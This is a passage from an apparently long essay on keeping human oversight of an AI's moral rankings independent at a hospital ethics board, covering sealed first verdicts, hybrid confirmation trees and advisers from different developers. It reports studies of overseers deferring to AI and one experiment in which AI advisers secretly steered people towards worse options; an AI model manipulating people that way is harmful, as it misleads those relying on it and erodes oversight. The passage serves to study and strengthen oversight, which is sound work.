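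The burden varies a lot with the person and the rule. Never-users who have no wish to start lose almost nothing, and a supervised afternoon without a phone is less than any juror puts up with. Some regular users might welcome a break, since 39% of users in Rainie and Anderson's survey said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers. Payment makes the exchange fairer to those who lose something, but it also attracts people who need the money, and a large enough fee could keep someone away from a tool that would have helped them earn more. Short terms and the right to leave freely would limit that harm but lead to more dropouts.

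A less obvious problem is moral. If talking to an AI sometimes helps people see a question better, panel members would have to keep worse views than they might have had, so that others can measure the difference. In medical trials, doctors may withhold a treatment from a control group as long as experts are uncertain whether it works, and they must stop the trial once the answer is clear. Nobody yet knows whether AI advice improves people's moral judgment on the whole, so an unexposed panel meets that standard today. A hospital that sets up a panel should write down in advance what evidence would mean it no longer meets the standard, and release members from the rule against AI advice if that evidence arrives.

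## Recording a moral judgment before asking an AI

An unexposed panel shows what people outside the hospital's board think. The hospital could also preserve its board members' own views by having each of them record a verdict before seeing the AI's ranking. This doesn't require anyone to give up their chatbot, and it records the judgment of the people who have the power to object.

Some public institutions show officials the AI's assessment first. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether an inmate will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes how officials see the system's assessment, then press one button to confirm it or another to modify it. They disagree with the system 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. They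 may still be right to agree so often, because most of the ratings could be low and correct. But nobody can tell how many officials share the system's view and how many just press the button, because they don't record their own judgment first.

### The sealing protocol

For the hospital's board, the procedure could run in six steps.

1. The member reads the case from a briefing that people wrote, without the AI's ranking or summary.
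2. The member records a verdict, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a few sentences of reasons. "Undecided" is an acceptable verdict, but the member then has to write down what would settle the matter.
3. Software adds the time and seals the entry, so that nobody can edit it, including the member.
4. Only then does the software show the AI's ranking and its argument.
5. The member gives a final verdict, which may differ from the first.
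6. If the verdict or the confidence has changed, the member writes down why. It could be a fact they had missed, an argument, or simply trust in the AI.

A small board could seal each entry in a signed envelope and keep it in a clerk's safe. A digital version can use a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The software combines the entry with a random string of characters, computes the fingerprint and immediately sends it to an outside auditor. Changing even one word of the entry would change the fingerprint, so the auditor can later confirm that the entry is the original. Without the random string, the auditor could discover a one-word verdict by fingerprinting "approve" and "reject" and seeing which one matched. The auditor should accept only one fingerprint per member and case, or a member could seal both verdicts and later produce whichever looked better. The fingerprint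 can't be used to restore an altered entry, so someone outside the hospital should also hold an encrypted copy.

Recording a moral judgment before asking an AI might protect overseers from its influence, if people who have committed to a verdict are harder to sway. That depends on human psychology, so it needs to be tested in experiments. The procedure might also preserve a record of what overseers thought before the AI swayed them, which would be useful even if they all changed their minds afterward. For this, overseers only need to record their judgments honestly, and the record needs to remain unaltered until someone reads it.

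### Sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists already record judgments before seeing information that could bias them. In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that each examiner had matched years earlier in real casework. They told the examiners that the FBI had wrongly matched this pair when it linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the earlier verdict.

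In 2008, Dan Krane and colleagues proposed a method called sequential unmasking to reduce bias in interpreting DNA evidence. The analyst interprets the sample from the crime scene, writes down which genetic profiles could have contributed to it, and only then sees the suspect's profile. An analyst who saw the suspect's profile first might read a faint signal as a match. In a version Dror and colleagues published in 2015, examiners may revise their first analysis after seeing the suspect's sample, but only within limits, and they must record the change.

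The board's protocol copies that order, but the comparison has limits. A laboratory can permanently hide information such as whether the suspect confessed, because it has no bearing on whether two prints match. The AI's arguments may well bear on who should get a bed, so the board has to read them eventually if it wants to benefit from them. The board also has more reason to keep both of a member's verdicts, because it may never find out which was better, whereas a forensic mistake can come to light, as the FBI's did when Spanish police identified another man.

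### Whether people keep their first verdict

Writing a judgment down seems to help protect it. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants judge the length of lines. Participants who first wrote down their own answer conformed much less, even when they knew they would throw the paper away. But anyone can see the correct answer when judging lines, and the pressure came from other people, whom participants may have followed only to avoid embarrassment.

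In *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) tested whether people keep a moral choice when an AI opposes it. In the last of four studies, 358 people recruited through the University of Regensburg considered the two trolley dilemmas and two everyday ones, about helping a neighbour and a homeless man. They chose an option, read two sentences of advice labelled as coming from ChatGPT or from a previous participant, and then marked on a slider which option they would choose now. The advice supported or opposed their first choice at random.

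People switched in 13.1% of trials when the opposing advice was labeled as ChatGPT's, compared with 16.7% for human advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rates varied much more with the dilemma and the direction of the advice, as shown in the table, which combines both kinds of adviser.

| Dilemma | Opposing advice | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | Do not push | 10 of 31 (32.3%) |
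| Bridge | Push | 5 of 103 (4.9%) |
| Switch | Do not divert | 7 of 52 (13.5%) |
| Switch | Divert | 12 of 91 (13.2%) |
| Neighbour | Altruistic | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |
| Neighbour | Selfish | 11 of 97 (11.3%) |
| Homeless man | Altruistic | 14 of 57 (24.6%) |
| Homeless man | Selfish | 9 of 90 (10.0%) |

In three of the four dilemmas, people who had first chosen the less popular option yielded to the advice more often. Wolff attributes this to advice working as a social corrective that pulls people back towards accepted norms. If so, an overseer with an unusual objection would be the easiest to talk out of it. But some participants probably answered carelessly, and careless answers make up a larger share of the less popular choices, so some who switched may only have been correcting a mistake.

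A few people also switched when the advice agreed with them. In Wolff's statistical model of the everyday dilemmas, a typical participant who first chose the selfish option kept it 93% of the time after supportive advice and 76% after opposing advice. For the altruistic option, the figures were 97% and 95%. By that estimate, opposing advice increased switching away from selfish choices by about 17 percentage points and hardly affected switching away from altruistic ones.

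Wolff also reports that slider ratings moved towards the advice even when people did not switch sides, with a gap of about 45 points between selfish and altruistic advice in the everyday dilemmas. Wolff is almost certainly misreading the ratings. The comparison uses only trials in which the advice opposed the first choice, so everyone who got selfish advice had first chosen the altruistic option, and vice versa. About nine in ten of the people given selfish advice kept their altruistic choice, so their average rating of about 20 must lie at the altruistic end of the slider, and the other group's average of about 65 on the selfish side. The gap mainly shows that people kept their first choices. Nobody used the slider before reading the advice, so the study cannot show how far anyone moved along it.

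Wolff's study also had no group that saw the advice before choosing, so the low switching rate could just as easily be due to weak advice as to choosing first protecting people from its influence.

US military cadets changed their judgments more in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025). For three months, 62 cadets worked in simulated command exercises with an assistant, 41 with a humanoid robot and 21 with a human. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, which ranged from saving all the civilians by sacrificing all the soldiers to doing the reverse. They gave one judgment without advice, a second after the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, and a third after it recommended minimising civilian deaths instead.

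After the first recommendation, 30 cadets changed their judgment. The share was about the same whether the recommendation came from the robot or the human. Of those 30, 28 changed again after the second recommendation, and 16 returned to their original answer. These 16 may have followed advice twice rather than recovered their own view, because the second recommendation pushed in the opposite direction to the first. If the researchers had recorded only the first and last answers, these cadets would have appeared never to change their judgment, so an institution should log every change. Some of the changes may have had nothing to do with advice. No cadets answered three times without advice for comparison, and a five-point scale picks up small shifts that a choice between two options would hide.

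The strongest evidence of experts deferring to AI comes from outside ethics. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty professional analysts used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it or shut it down. The task required four analytical choices, each with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. A coin flip determined which answer the agent favoured, and the agent argued honestly for it. The analysts, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

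KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its side before the analyst did in 77% of the decisions, and that many analysts probably had no opinion by then. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports 38 cases in which the analyst voiced a preference first. Those analysts switched 60% of the time if the agent then disagreed and 6% if it agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of the agent's disagreement at 53 percentage points.

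The trial did not test a sealing protocol, because the analysts took sides unasked in the course of their work and were free to drop their positions quietly. A considered verdict with written reasons may be harder to abandon than a passing remark to a coding agent. But one analyst spent more than 40 minutes on the background material and wrote a detailed plan before using the agent. When the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst accepted its recommendation in a one-line reply.

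Rating the options beforehand did not protect people from deliberately bad advice either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. The 233 participants rated four ways of handling a financial or emotional decision, consulted an AI adviser and rated the options again. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers moved preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful.

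These rates are not directly comparable, because two sentences about a familiar dilemma put less pressure on someone than an hour's work with an agent that writes their code. An institution that keeps a sealed record of people's first judgments should still expect many of them to change their minds after consulting an AI, and more to do so when the AI can present a long or technical case.

### Showing advice before or after a first answer

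Testing whether a first answer protects people requires comparing people who give one with people who see the advice straight away. Agudo and colleagues did this with 150 people in Spain, who judged the guilt of defendants in three criminal cases. In each case, participants read seven witness statements that pointed to the same verdict and saw an AI assessment that was wrong. About half saw the assessment before judging and the rest saw it afterwards. Across this experiment and a follow-up, wrong assessments reduced accuracy most when participants saw them before judging.

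Agudo and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with similar results. Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People who gave their own estimate, saw an algorithm's and then answered again were the most accurate, ahead of those who saw the algorithm's estimate first and those who never saw it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Participants who answered before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often, though still sometimes.

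In a 2026 experiment on face matching, people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. Delaying the advice until after their first answer also made them disregard correct advice. That suggests committing to an answer makes people more stubborn but no better at telling good advice from bad. All of these tasks have right answers, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison on moral questions.

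Stubbornness reduces accuracy more when the AI is better. The overseer in the running example is right 78% of the time alone, so ignoring an AI that is right 80% of the time would give up only two percentage points of accuracy. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the overseer's habits stayed the same, the overseer would be right 79.5% of the time alone, and ignoring the AI would give up more than 15 points. The hospital can avoid this loss if it seals verdicts only to keep a record, because members may then follow the AI freely. The hospital could also combine the sealed verdict with the AI's verdict, instead of asking the member to revise.

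### Keeping a record of what people thought

The record can be valuable even if sealing it protects nobody. At a deferral rate of 90%, the board's final agreement is almost worthless as evidence, but agreement sealed beforehand would keep its full value because the AI had not yet influenced the members on that case. Out of 1,000 rankings, the board would have sealed 300 objections and upheld 30 of them. The hospital could calculate the 90% deferral rate from these records, but not from final verdicts alone.

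Some of those 270 dropped objections might reflect second thoughts unrelated to the AI. To measure this, the hospital could withhold the advice in a random share of cases and still ask for a second verdict. With old cases, where no patient is waiting, it could also copy Anthropic's design and randomly choose which side the AI argues. Neither method shows whether a member who changed their mind had deferred to the AI or learned something. The hospital asks them in step six of the protocol, but the analysts in Anthropic's trial suggest that people don't report this reliably.

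Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Yet 77% repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A board member might therefore remember objecting to a ranking but not why, so the written reasons would be the hardest part of the sealed entry to reconstruct later.

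People are also bad at noticing when someone has changed their recorded answers. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and they study it by secretly swapping people's answers and asking them to explain the new ones. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed some of people's answers to moral questions moments after they gave them. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said. In a 2026 study, participants missed 91% of swapped preferences.

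If somebody altered the board's entries, the members might well defend the altered versions, so the hospital cannot rely on them to catch tampering. It has to store the record where it cannot be changed by anyone with an interest in the result, including the hospital's managers, the AI's developer and any AI agent that can write to the hospital's files.

Members also need to seal their views on the choices that lead to a recommendation before the AI has any part in the case. In triage, these include whether to count years of life saved or only lives, and whether a patient's children should matter. In Anthropic's trial, the side the agent took on the final recommendation shifted that recommendation by about 17 percentage points, which could be chance. But the sides it took on the four earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with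 61% for always guessing the more common one. If the analysts had worked with the agent for an hour and then sealed only their final recommendation, the sealed entry would already have reflected most of the agent's influence.

### Room for "undecided"

An experiment on suspended judgment found that access to AI made people almost entirely unwilling to say they didn't know. This would be a loss for a hospital ethics board, because "undecided" may be the most honest verdict on a hard case, and if several members gave it, the hospital would know the case was hard.

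A sealed "undecided" also helps the hospital see which final verdicts came from the AI. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions in Anthropic's trial, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Suppose board members seal "undecided" in 40 cases out of 100 and have a firm view on all 100 after reading the AI's argument. The AI probably settled most of those 40, so the hospital should not count the members' agreement on them as independent support. If the form had forced a choice, members would have guessed, and guesses that matched the AI's verdict would have looked like independent agreement.

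The option gives busy members an easy way to avoid making a judgment, so the protocol asks anyone who chooses it to say what would settle the matter. The hospital can also check whether some members choose it far more often than their colleagues on the same cases.

### What sealing costs

The main drawback is the time it takes. If a member needs 15 minutes to read a case, reach a verdict and write down reasons, nine members would spend 2,250 hours on 1,000 cases. Sealing verdicts on only a random sample of 150 cases would cut that to about 340 hours, and the hospital could still measure a 30% objection rate to within about seven percentage points. Its estimate of how often members drop their objections would be less precise, with a margin of up to 15 points, because it would have only about 45 objections to follow. Sealing is also impractical when two patients urgently need the same bed,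 so it suits reviews of past rankings and the rules behind them better than live decisions.

Members may also do worse work alone. In Anthropic's trial, 11 further analysts chose not to use the agent. 新智元 reports that they took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used it, and that six of the 11 made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50. The 11 may have differed from the others to begin with, since they chose to work alone. Ethics board members don't write code, but they can overlook a line in a long medical file. If the AI points out such a line after the verdict is sealed, the member should correct the verdict, and the log will record that a fact prompted the change.

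Effort is harder to secure than time. A member who knows that the AI's answer is coming may write something hastily to get to it, and a careless entry is independent of the AI but weak as evidence. The random cases in which no advice follows would help too, because members could not count on the AI to correct a careless first verdict. People may also dislike the procedure. Buçinca and colleagues found that users gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced reliance on wrong advice. Members may also worry about lawsuits, since the family of a patient who did not get the bed could use a sealed note saying that the patient deserved it. If that worry makes members write cautiously, the record will be less honest.

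Even a careful and honest entry is independent only of the advice that came after it. Sealing it cannot show whether a member asked a chatbot about the case beforehand, or undo the influence of earlier AI use. The cadets gave their "first" judgment after three months with a robot or human assistant. The two groups' first answers were similar, but nobody had measured their views before the three months began, so either assistant could already have influenced them. The hospital could look for this earlier influence by comparing its members' sealed verdicts with those of a panel that hasn't used AI. Entries from before the board first used the AI would also help, although they become outdated.

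## Counting the first judgment instead of revising it

The sealing protocol still lets the AI sway a member's final verdict. The hospital could instead combine the sealed verdict, unrevised, with the AI's. Members would then not have to judge whether the AI's advice was good enough to change their minds.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a simple way of doing this, the *hybrid confirmation tree*. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer makes the final decision. At least one human therefore backs every decision, and no one sees the AI's answer before judging.

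### How accurate the tree should be

Let p_H be the probability that a person judges a case correctly and p_AI the probability that the AI does, and assume for now that their errors are independent. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The person and the AI are both right, with probability p_H·p_AI.
- The person is right, the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker is right, with probability p_H²(1 − p_AI).
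- The person is wrong, the AI is right and the tie-breaker is right, with probability (1 − p_H)·p_AI·p_H.

The tree's accuracy is the sum of these three probabilities. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, or 82.6%. A majority vote of three such people would be right 78.4% of the time. The tree also needs fewer human judgments. The person and the AI disagree in 38% of cases, so it averages 1.38 judgments per case, compared with 2.42 for a majority vote that calls the third person only to break a tie.

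In this example the tree also beats the AI alone, but only because the AI is not much more accurate than the people. The tree corrects the AI's wrong answers only when both people are right, and it overturns the AI's right answers only when both are wrong. It therefore beats the AI only if the AI's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. For people who are right 70% of the time, the AI's accuracy has to be below about 84%.

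*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, applied the method to six datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and geopolitical forecasting. The method was more accurate than a three-person majority on all six and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but the AI alone was more accurate still on every dataset. An institution that cared only about accuracy on those tasks would have dropped the humans. A hospital that wants to check an AI's moral judgments can't drop them, because it doesn't know how accurate the AI is.

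### How it compares with taking advice

*Beyond AI advice* compares the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets with 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. Each dataset included judgments people made without AI, so the researchers could pair those people up and work out what the tree would have decided. The tie-breakers did not know they were breaking a tie, and people who did know might take more care.

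The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 on average. It needed a second person in 20% of cases when experienced doctors classified growths in the bowel, and in 49% when people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The tree also did better than 11 of 16 versions of the advice that included an explanation from the AI, and worse than three. All three involved the hotel reviews, where unaided people were right only 51% of the time, so a tie-breaker was little better than chance.

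The tree did well mainly because people often reject good advice. When the AI was right and a person had disagreed with it, advised people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Tie-breakers, who didn't know what the AI had said, gave its answer 71% of the time. This difference mattered often because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

In six of the ten datasets, the advised people had already judged the same cases alone. The comparison in those datasets resembles the hospital's choice between letting members revise their first verdicts and counting those verdicts unchanged. Counting them unchanged gave better results on average.

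### When the AI is wrong

The hospital's board is there for the cases the AI gets wrong. In those cases, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people and 17 points less accurate than people without any AI. When a person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, while advised people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time.

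Some of this loss comes from the rule itself. A person working alone can correct the AI by being right, but under the tree two people must be right. If people are right 70% of the time and errors are independent, one person corrects 70% of the AI's mistakes and the tree corrects 49%.

Tie-breakers were right 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% when it was wrong, so the cases that misled the AI tended to mislead people too. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, the two rates would have been equal. The judges worked independently of the AI but still tended to make errors on the same cases. This result is less encouraging than the team's earlier work on skin cancer, summarised in *Hybrid Confirmation Trees*, which credited the method's success to uncorrelated errors between humans and AI.

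Human and AI errors overlap only partly, though. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, many of them close to real oversight work, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. Even so, human and model errors correlated at 0.41, compared with 0.60 for two models from different companies. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of fake legal evidence, the correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. These figures vary by task, so the overlap on moral questions could be quite different.

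The 80% figure seems to favour advice over the tree, but it may not hold for a chatbot that argues. Most of the AIs in the ten datasets gave only a label or a probability, which is easy to ignore. Advised people also rejected correct advice about two-thirds of the time, so much of the 80% may reflect the same stubbornness that appeared in the face-matching experiment. In Anthropic's trial, analysts dropped 60% of their stated preferences when the agent disagreed. If overseers gave in to a wrong AI that often, they would keep only 40% of their correct objections, fewer than the tie-breakers upheld.

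When Shi and colleagues showed raters a model's candidate answers with reasons before they chose one, groups were right on 20.6% of the items Sonnet got wrong, down from 36.7%. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't prove the suggestions caused the drop.

The tree's average advantage also depends on the AI usually being right. The tree did 10.4 points better than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time. That rate is easy to exceed in diagnosing skin cancer, but nobody knows whether an AI exceeds it on the moral questions that divide an ethics board.

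### What carries over to moral questions

All of these tasks had known correct answers. The idea behind the tree goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a majority of independent voters, each right more often than not, becomes more reliable as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) points to doubts about using the theorem to decide whose values an AI should follow. The voters may not be independent or competent, and there may be no truth for them to find, which are also problems for an ethics board.

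The hospital therefore couldn't tell whether the tree had improved its decisions, or who should break ties. Berger and colleagues suggest having the most accurate judges break them, but a board has no accuracy scores to pick those judges by. If it picks someone at random, the outcome depends partly on luck. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people judged 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them chose the same action about two-thirds of the time. If opinion split the same way on every dilemma, the split would be about four to one, and a tie-breaker chosen at random would go against the majority in about one case out of five.

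The tree also stops when a person and an AI agree, even if their reasons differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found that three leading models matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 88% to 89% of 500 moral items. But the principles the models cited for calling an action wrong overlapped less with people's than people's did with one another's. A board member might put a patient first because she is sicker, while the AI puts the same patient first because she is younger. They might then disagree about the next patient.

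Counting such agreement as confirmation is a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls *correlation neglect*, which means treating two sources as independent when they partly repeat each other. In the running example, with 200 wrong rankings in 1,000, one unexposed member and the AI agree on 700, and 60 of those are wrong. The tree would pass all 60 without further review. The hospital should therefore also send a random sample of agreed cases for review, and have the reviewers compare the AI's reasons with the member's.

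Even without knowing which verdicts are right, the hospital can track how often sealed verdicts differ from the AI's rankings, for which kinds of patient, and whether the rate jumps when the developer updates the model. It should also count how often members disagree with each other, because some questions divide people whatever the AI says. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with Reddit users on 1,618 real dilemmas. The models' verdicts were close to the users' when the users agreed with each other, but not when they were split, partly because the models often kept giving the same verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. These counts don't establish who is right, but the hospital can use them to decide which cases need more people.

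### Three rules for a sealed verdict

The hospital should decide in advance whether a sealed verdict settles the case, counts as one vote, or only triggers a review. The table compares these rules on the same 1,000 rankings, on which the member makes 140 correct objections and 160 mistaken ones.

| Rule | Wrong rankings corrected | Right rankings overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sealed verdict decides | 140 | 160 | 78.0% |
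| One vote, tie-breaker as good as the member | 98 | 32 | 86.6% |
| One vote, tie-breaker as accurate as in Berger and colleagues' data | 66 | 46 | 82.0% |
| Review by people who never err | 140 | 0 | 94.0% |
| Review by people who follow the AI 90% of the time | 10 | 3 | 80.7% |

If the hospital follows the member's sealed verdict, it gets every correction the member can offer, but it also overturns 160 good rankings and is less accurate than the AI alone. This rule makes sense when a mistaken objection does little harm, such as when it only delays a patient's move to another ward by a day.

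Giving the verdict one vote protects most of the good rankings, but between 42 and 74 of the 140 correct objections are outvoted. Unusual objections are probably the most likely to be outvoted, because the tie-breaker and the AI may both give the conventional answer. The hospital could give more weight to confident verdicts, as in a method the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes for combining human and machine judgments. But Shi and colleagues tested many rules for choosing between a human answer and a model's, most of them based on confidence. Across 260 set-ups, the best rule for each set-up was on average 0.3 points less accurate than simply using whichever source, human or model, was more accurate overall.

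A review keeps all 300 objections open, but the number of mistakes it corrects depends on the reviewers. If they defer to the AI as heavily as the exposed board did, they correct only ten wrong rankings. Reviewers should therefore seal their own verdicts before reading the AI's argument.

Hospitals that screen for breast cancer already run reviews like this, with an AI raising the objections. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports a live trial in which an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an extra human review. Senior readers called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. About 90% of the extra reviews took no longer than a routine reading, but a moral objection would rarely be that quick to assess.

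The workload can grow considerably. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two human readers with an AI in past cases from 45,602 women, and had pairs of readers settle the cases that needed a further decision. Reviews rose by 142% at a centre that reviews only disagreements, and by 22% at one that reviews every recommendation to call a woman back.

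The reviewers, who could see the AI's assessment, also overruled it for 93 women it had rightly flagged. For 80 of them, doctors had found the cancer only later, after symptoms appeared or at the next screening. Some of the reviewers' scepticism was reasonable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases with a known location. But reviewers may also dismiss problems they can't see for themselves, and a board could dismiss a member's unusual moral objection for the same reason.

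Even so, a review suits moral questions better than the other two rules because the hospital doesn't have to assume that the member, the AI or a lone tie-breaker is usually right. It works for past rankings and the policies behind them, where there is time to gather facts and hear arguments. If a decision can wait an hour but not a week, the hospital could use a tie-breaker who hasn't seen the AI's answer and send any overruled objection to review afterwards.

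## Taking advice from models built by different developers

Overseers who seal their verdicts may still think alike if they all use the same chatbot at other times. Under the third proposal, they keep consulting AI but take advice from models built by different developers. If the models fail on different cases, a disagreement between them is a sign that the board should look more closely. And if members rely on several companies' models, no single company's values shape the whole board.

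### Ways of assigning advisers

The hospital could show every member the verdicts and arguments of several models side by side. This helps protect each member's decision, because someone who would have trusted one mistaken model may notice that another contradicts it. It does less to keep the board's views diverse, since all nine members read the same arguments and may find the same one convincing.

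Alternatively, the hospital could assign each member one adviser at random, so that three members use each of three companies' models. Each member is just as exposed to bad advice, but a mistake peculiar to one model reaches only a third of the board. Random assignment also helps show how much the advisers influence decisions, because if members approve more rankings with one company's model than with another's, the model is probably the cause. Reassigning advisers for every case makes that comparison more precise, because each member's own habits cancel out. But after a year, every member will have been influenced by all three models, and the board may be less diverse than if each member had kept one adviser.

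A second model can also serve only as a check. It judges each case without seeing the first AI's ranking, and the board hears its verdict only when the two differ. This protects individual decisions and adds little exposure to AI advice, but it doesn't diversify the members' own views. The second model should judge the case itself, not grade the first AI's argument. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

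### What a second adviser catches

Suppose two advisers each give the wrong verdict in 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of cases. For correlated errors, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

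P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. The table assumes 1,000 cases with only two possible verdicts each, so two wrong advisers always agree.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | First adviser's 100 mistakes that the second exposes | Chance the verdict is right, given agreement |
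|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90 | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67 or 68 | 96.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 | 94.0% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22 or 23 | 91.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 90.0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second adviser also contradicts the first in 45 cases where the first was right. The board can therefore use disagreements to choose which cases to review, but not to decide which adviser to believe.

The benefit of random assignment also depends on how correlated the advisers' errors are. Suppose all nine board members follow their advisers. If they share one adviser, the whole board is wrong in 10% of cases. With three independent advisers, the majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases and the whole board in 0.1%. At a correlation of 0.5, assuming the advisers' failures follow a standard statistical model called the beta-binomial, these figures rise to about 8.8% and 3.9%. The majority verdict would then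 be barely more reliable than with one shared adviser. But in about six out of ten cases that a given adviser got wrong, at least one member with a different adviser would object, which is enough if a single objection triggers a review.

In the formula, the advisers' error rates can matter as much as how different the advisers are. Replacing the second adviser with one that is wrong in only 5% of cases would reduce joint errors from 5.5% to 3.8%, about as much as lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they used 15 open-weight models' internal activity to read their verdicts on factual claims. Pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

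### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates to 1978, several people write the same program separately, and a vote among the programs overrides any single program's mistake. The method assumes that programs written separately will fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

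Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same test about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, including two tests on which eight programs failed.

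About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Drawing students from two universities did not help, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both. The students worked independently but found the same parts of the problem hard.

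Knight and Leveson concluded only that separate versions may be less reliable together than the theory predicts, and they cautioned that they had tested a single application. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these supporters of misdescribing it.

### Shared errors in language models

Language models from different developers also often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Mistakes were somewhat more similar between models from the same company, but they were also more similar between more accurate models, even those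 from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with accuracy among 130 models when they compared each model only with those from other developers.

More recent models also make strongly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56. On answers that differed in safety, which is closer to moral judgment, the correlation was 0.60 and average accuracy was 71%. Across all six frontier models in the study, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

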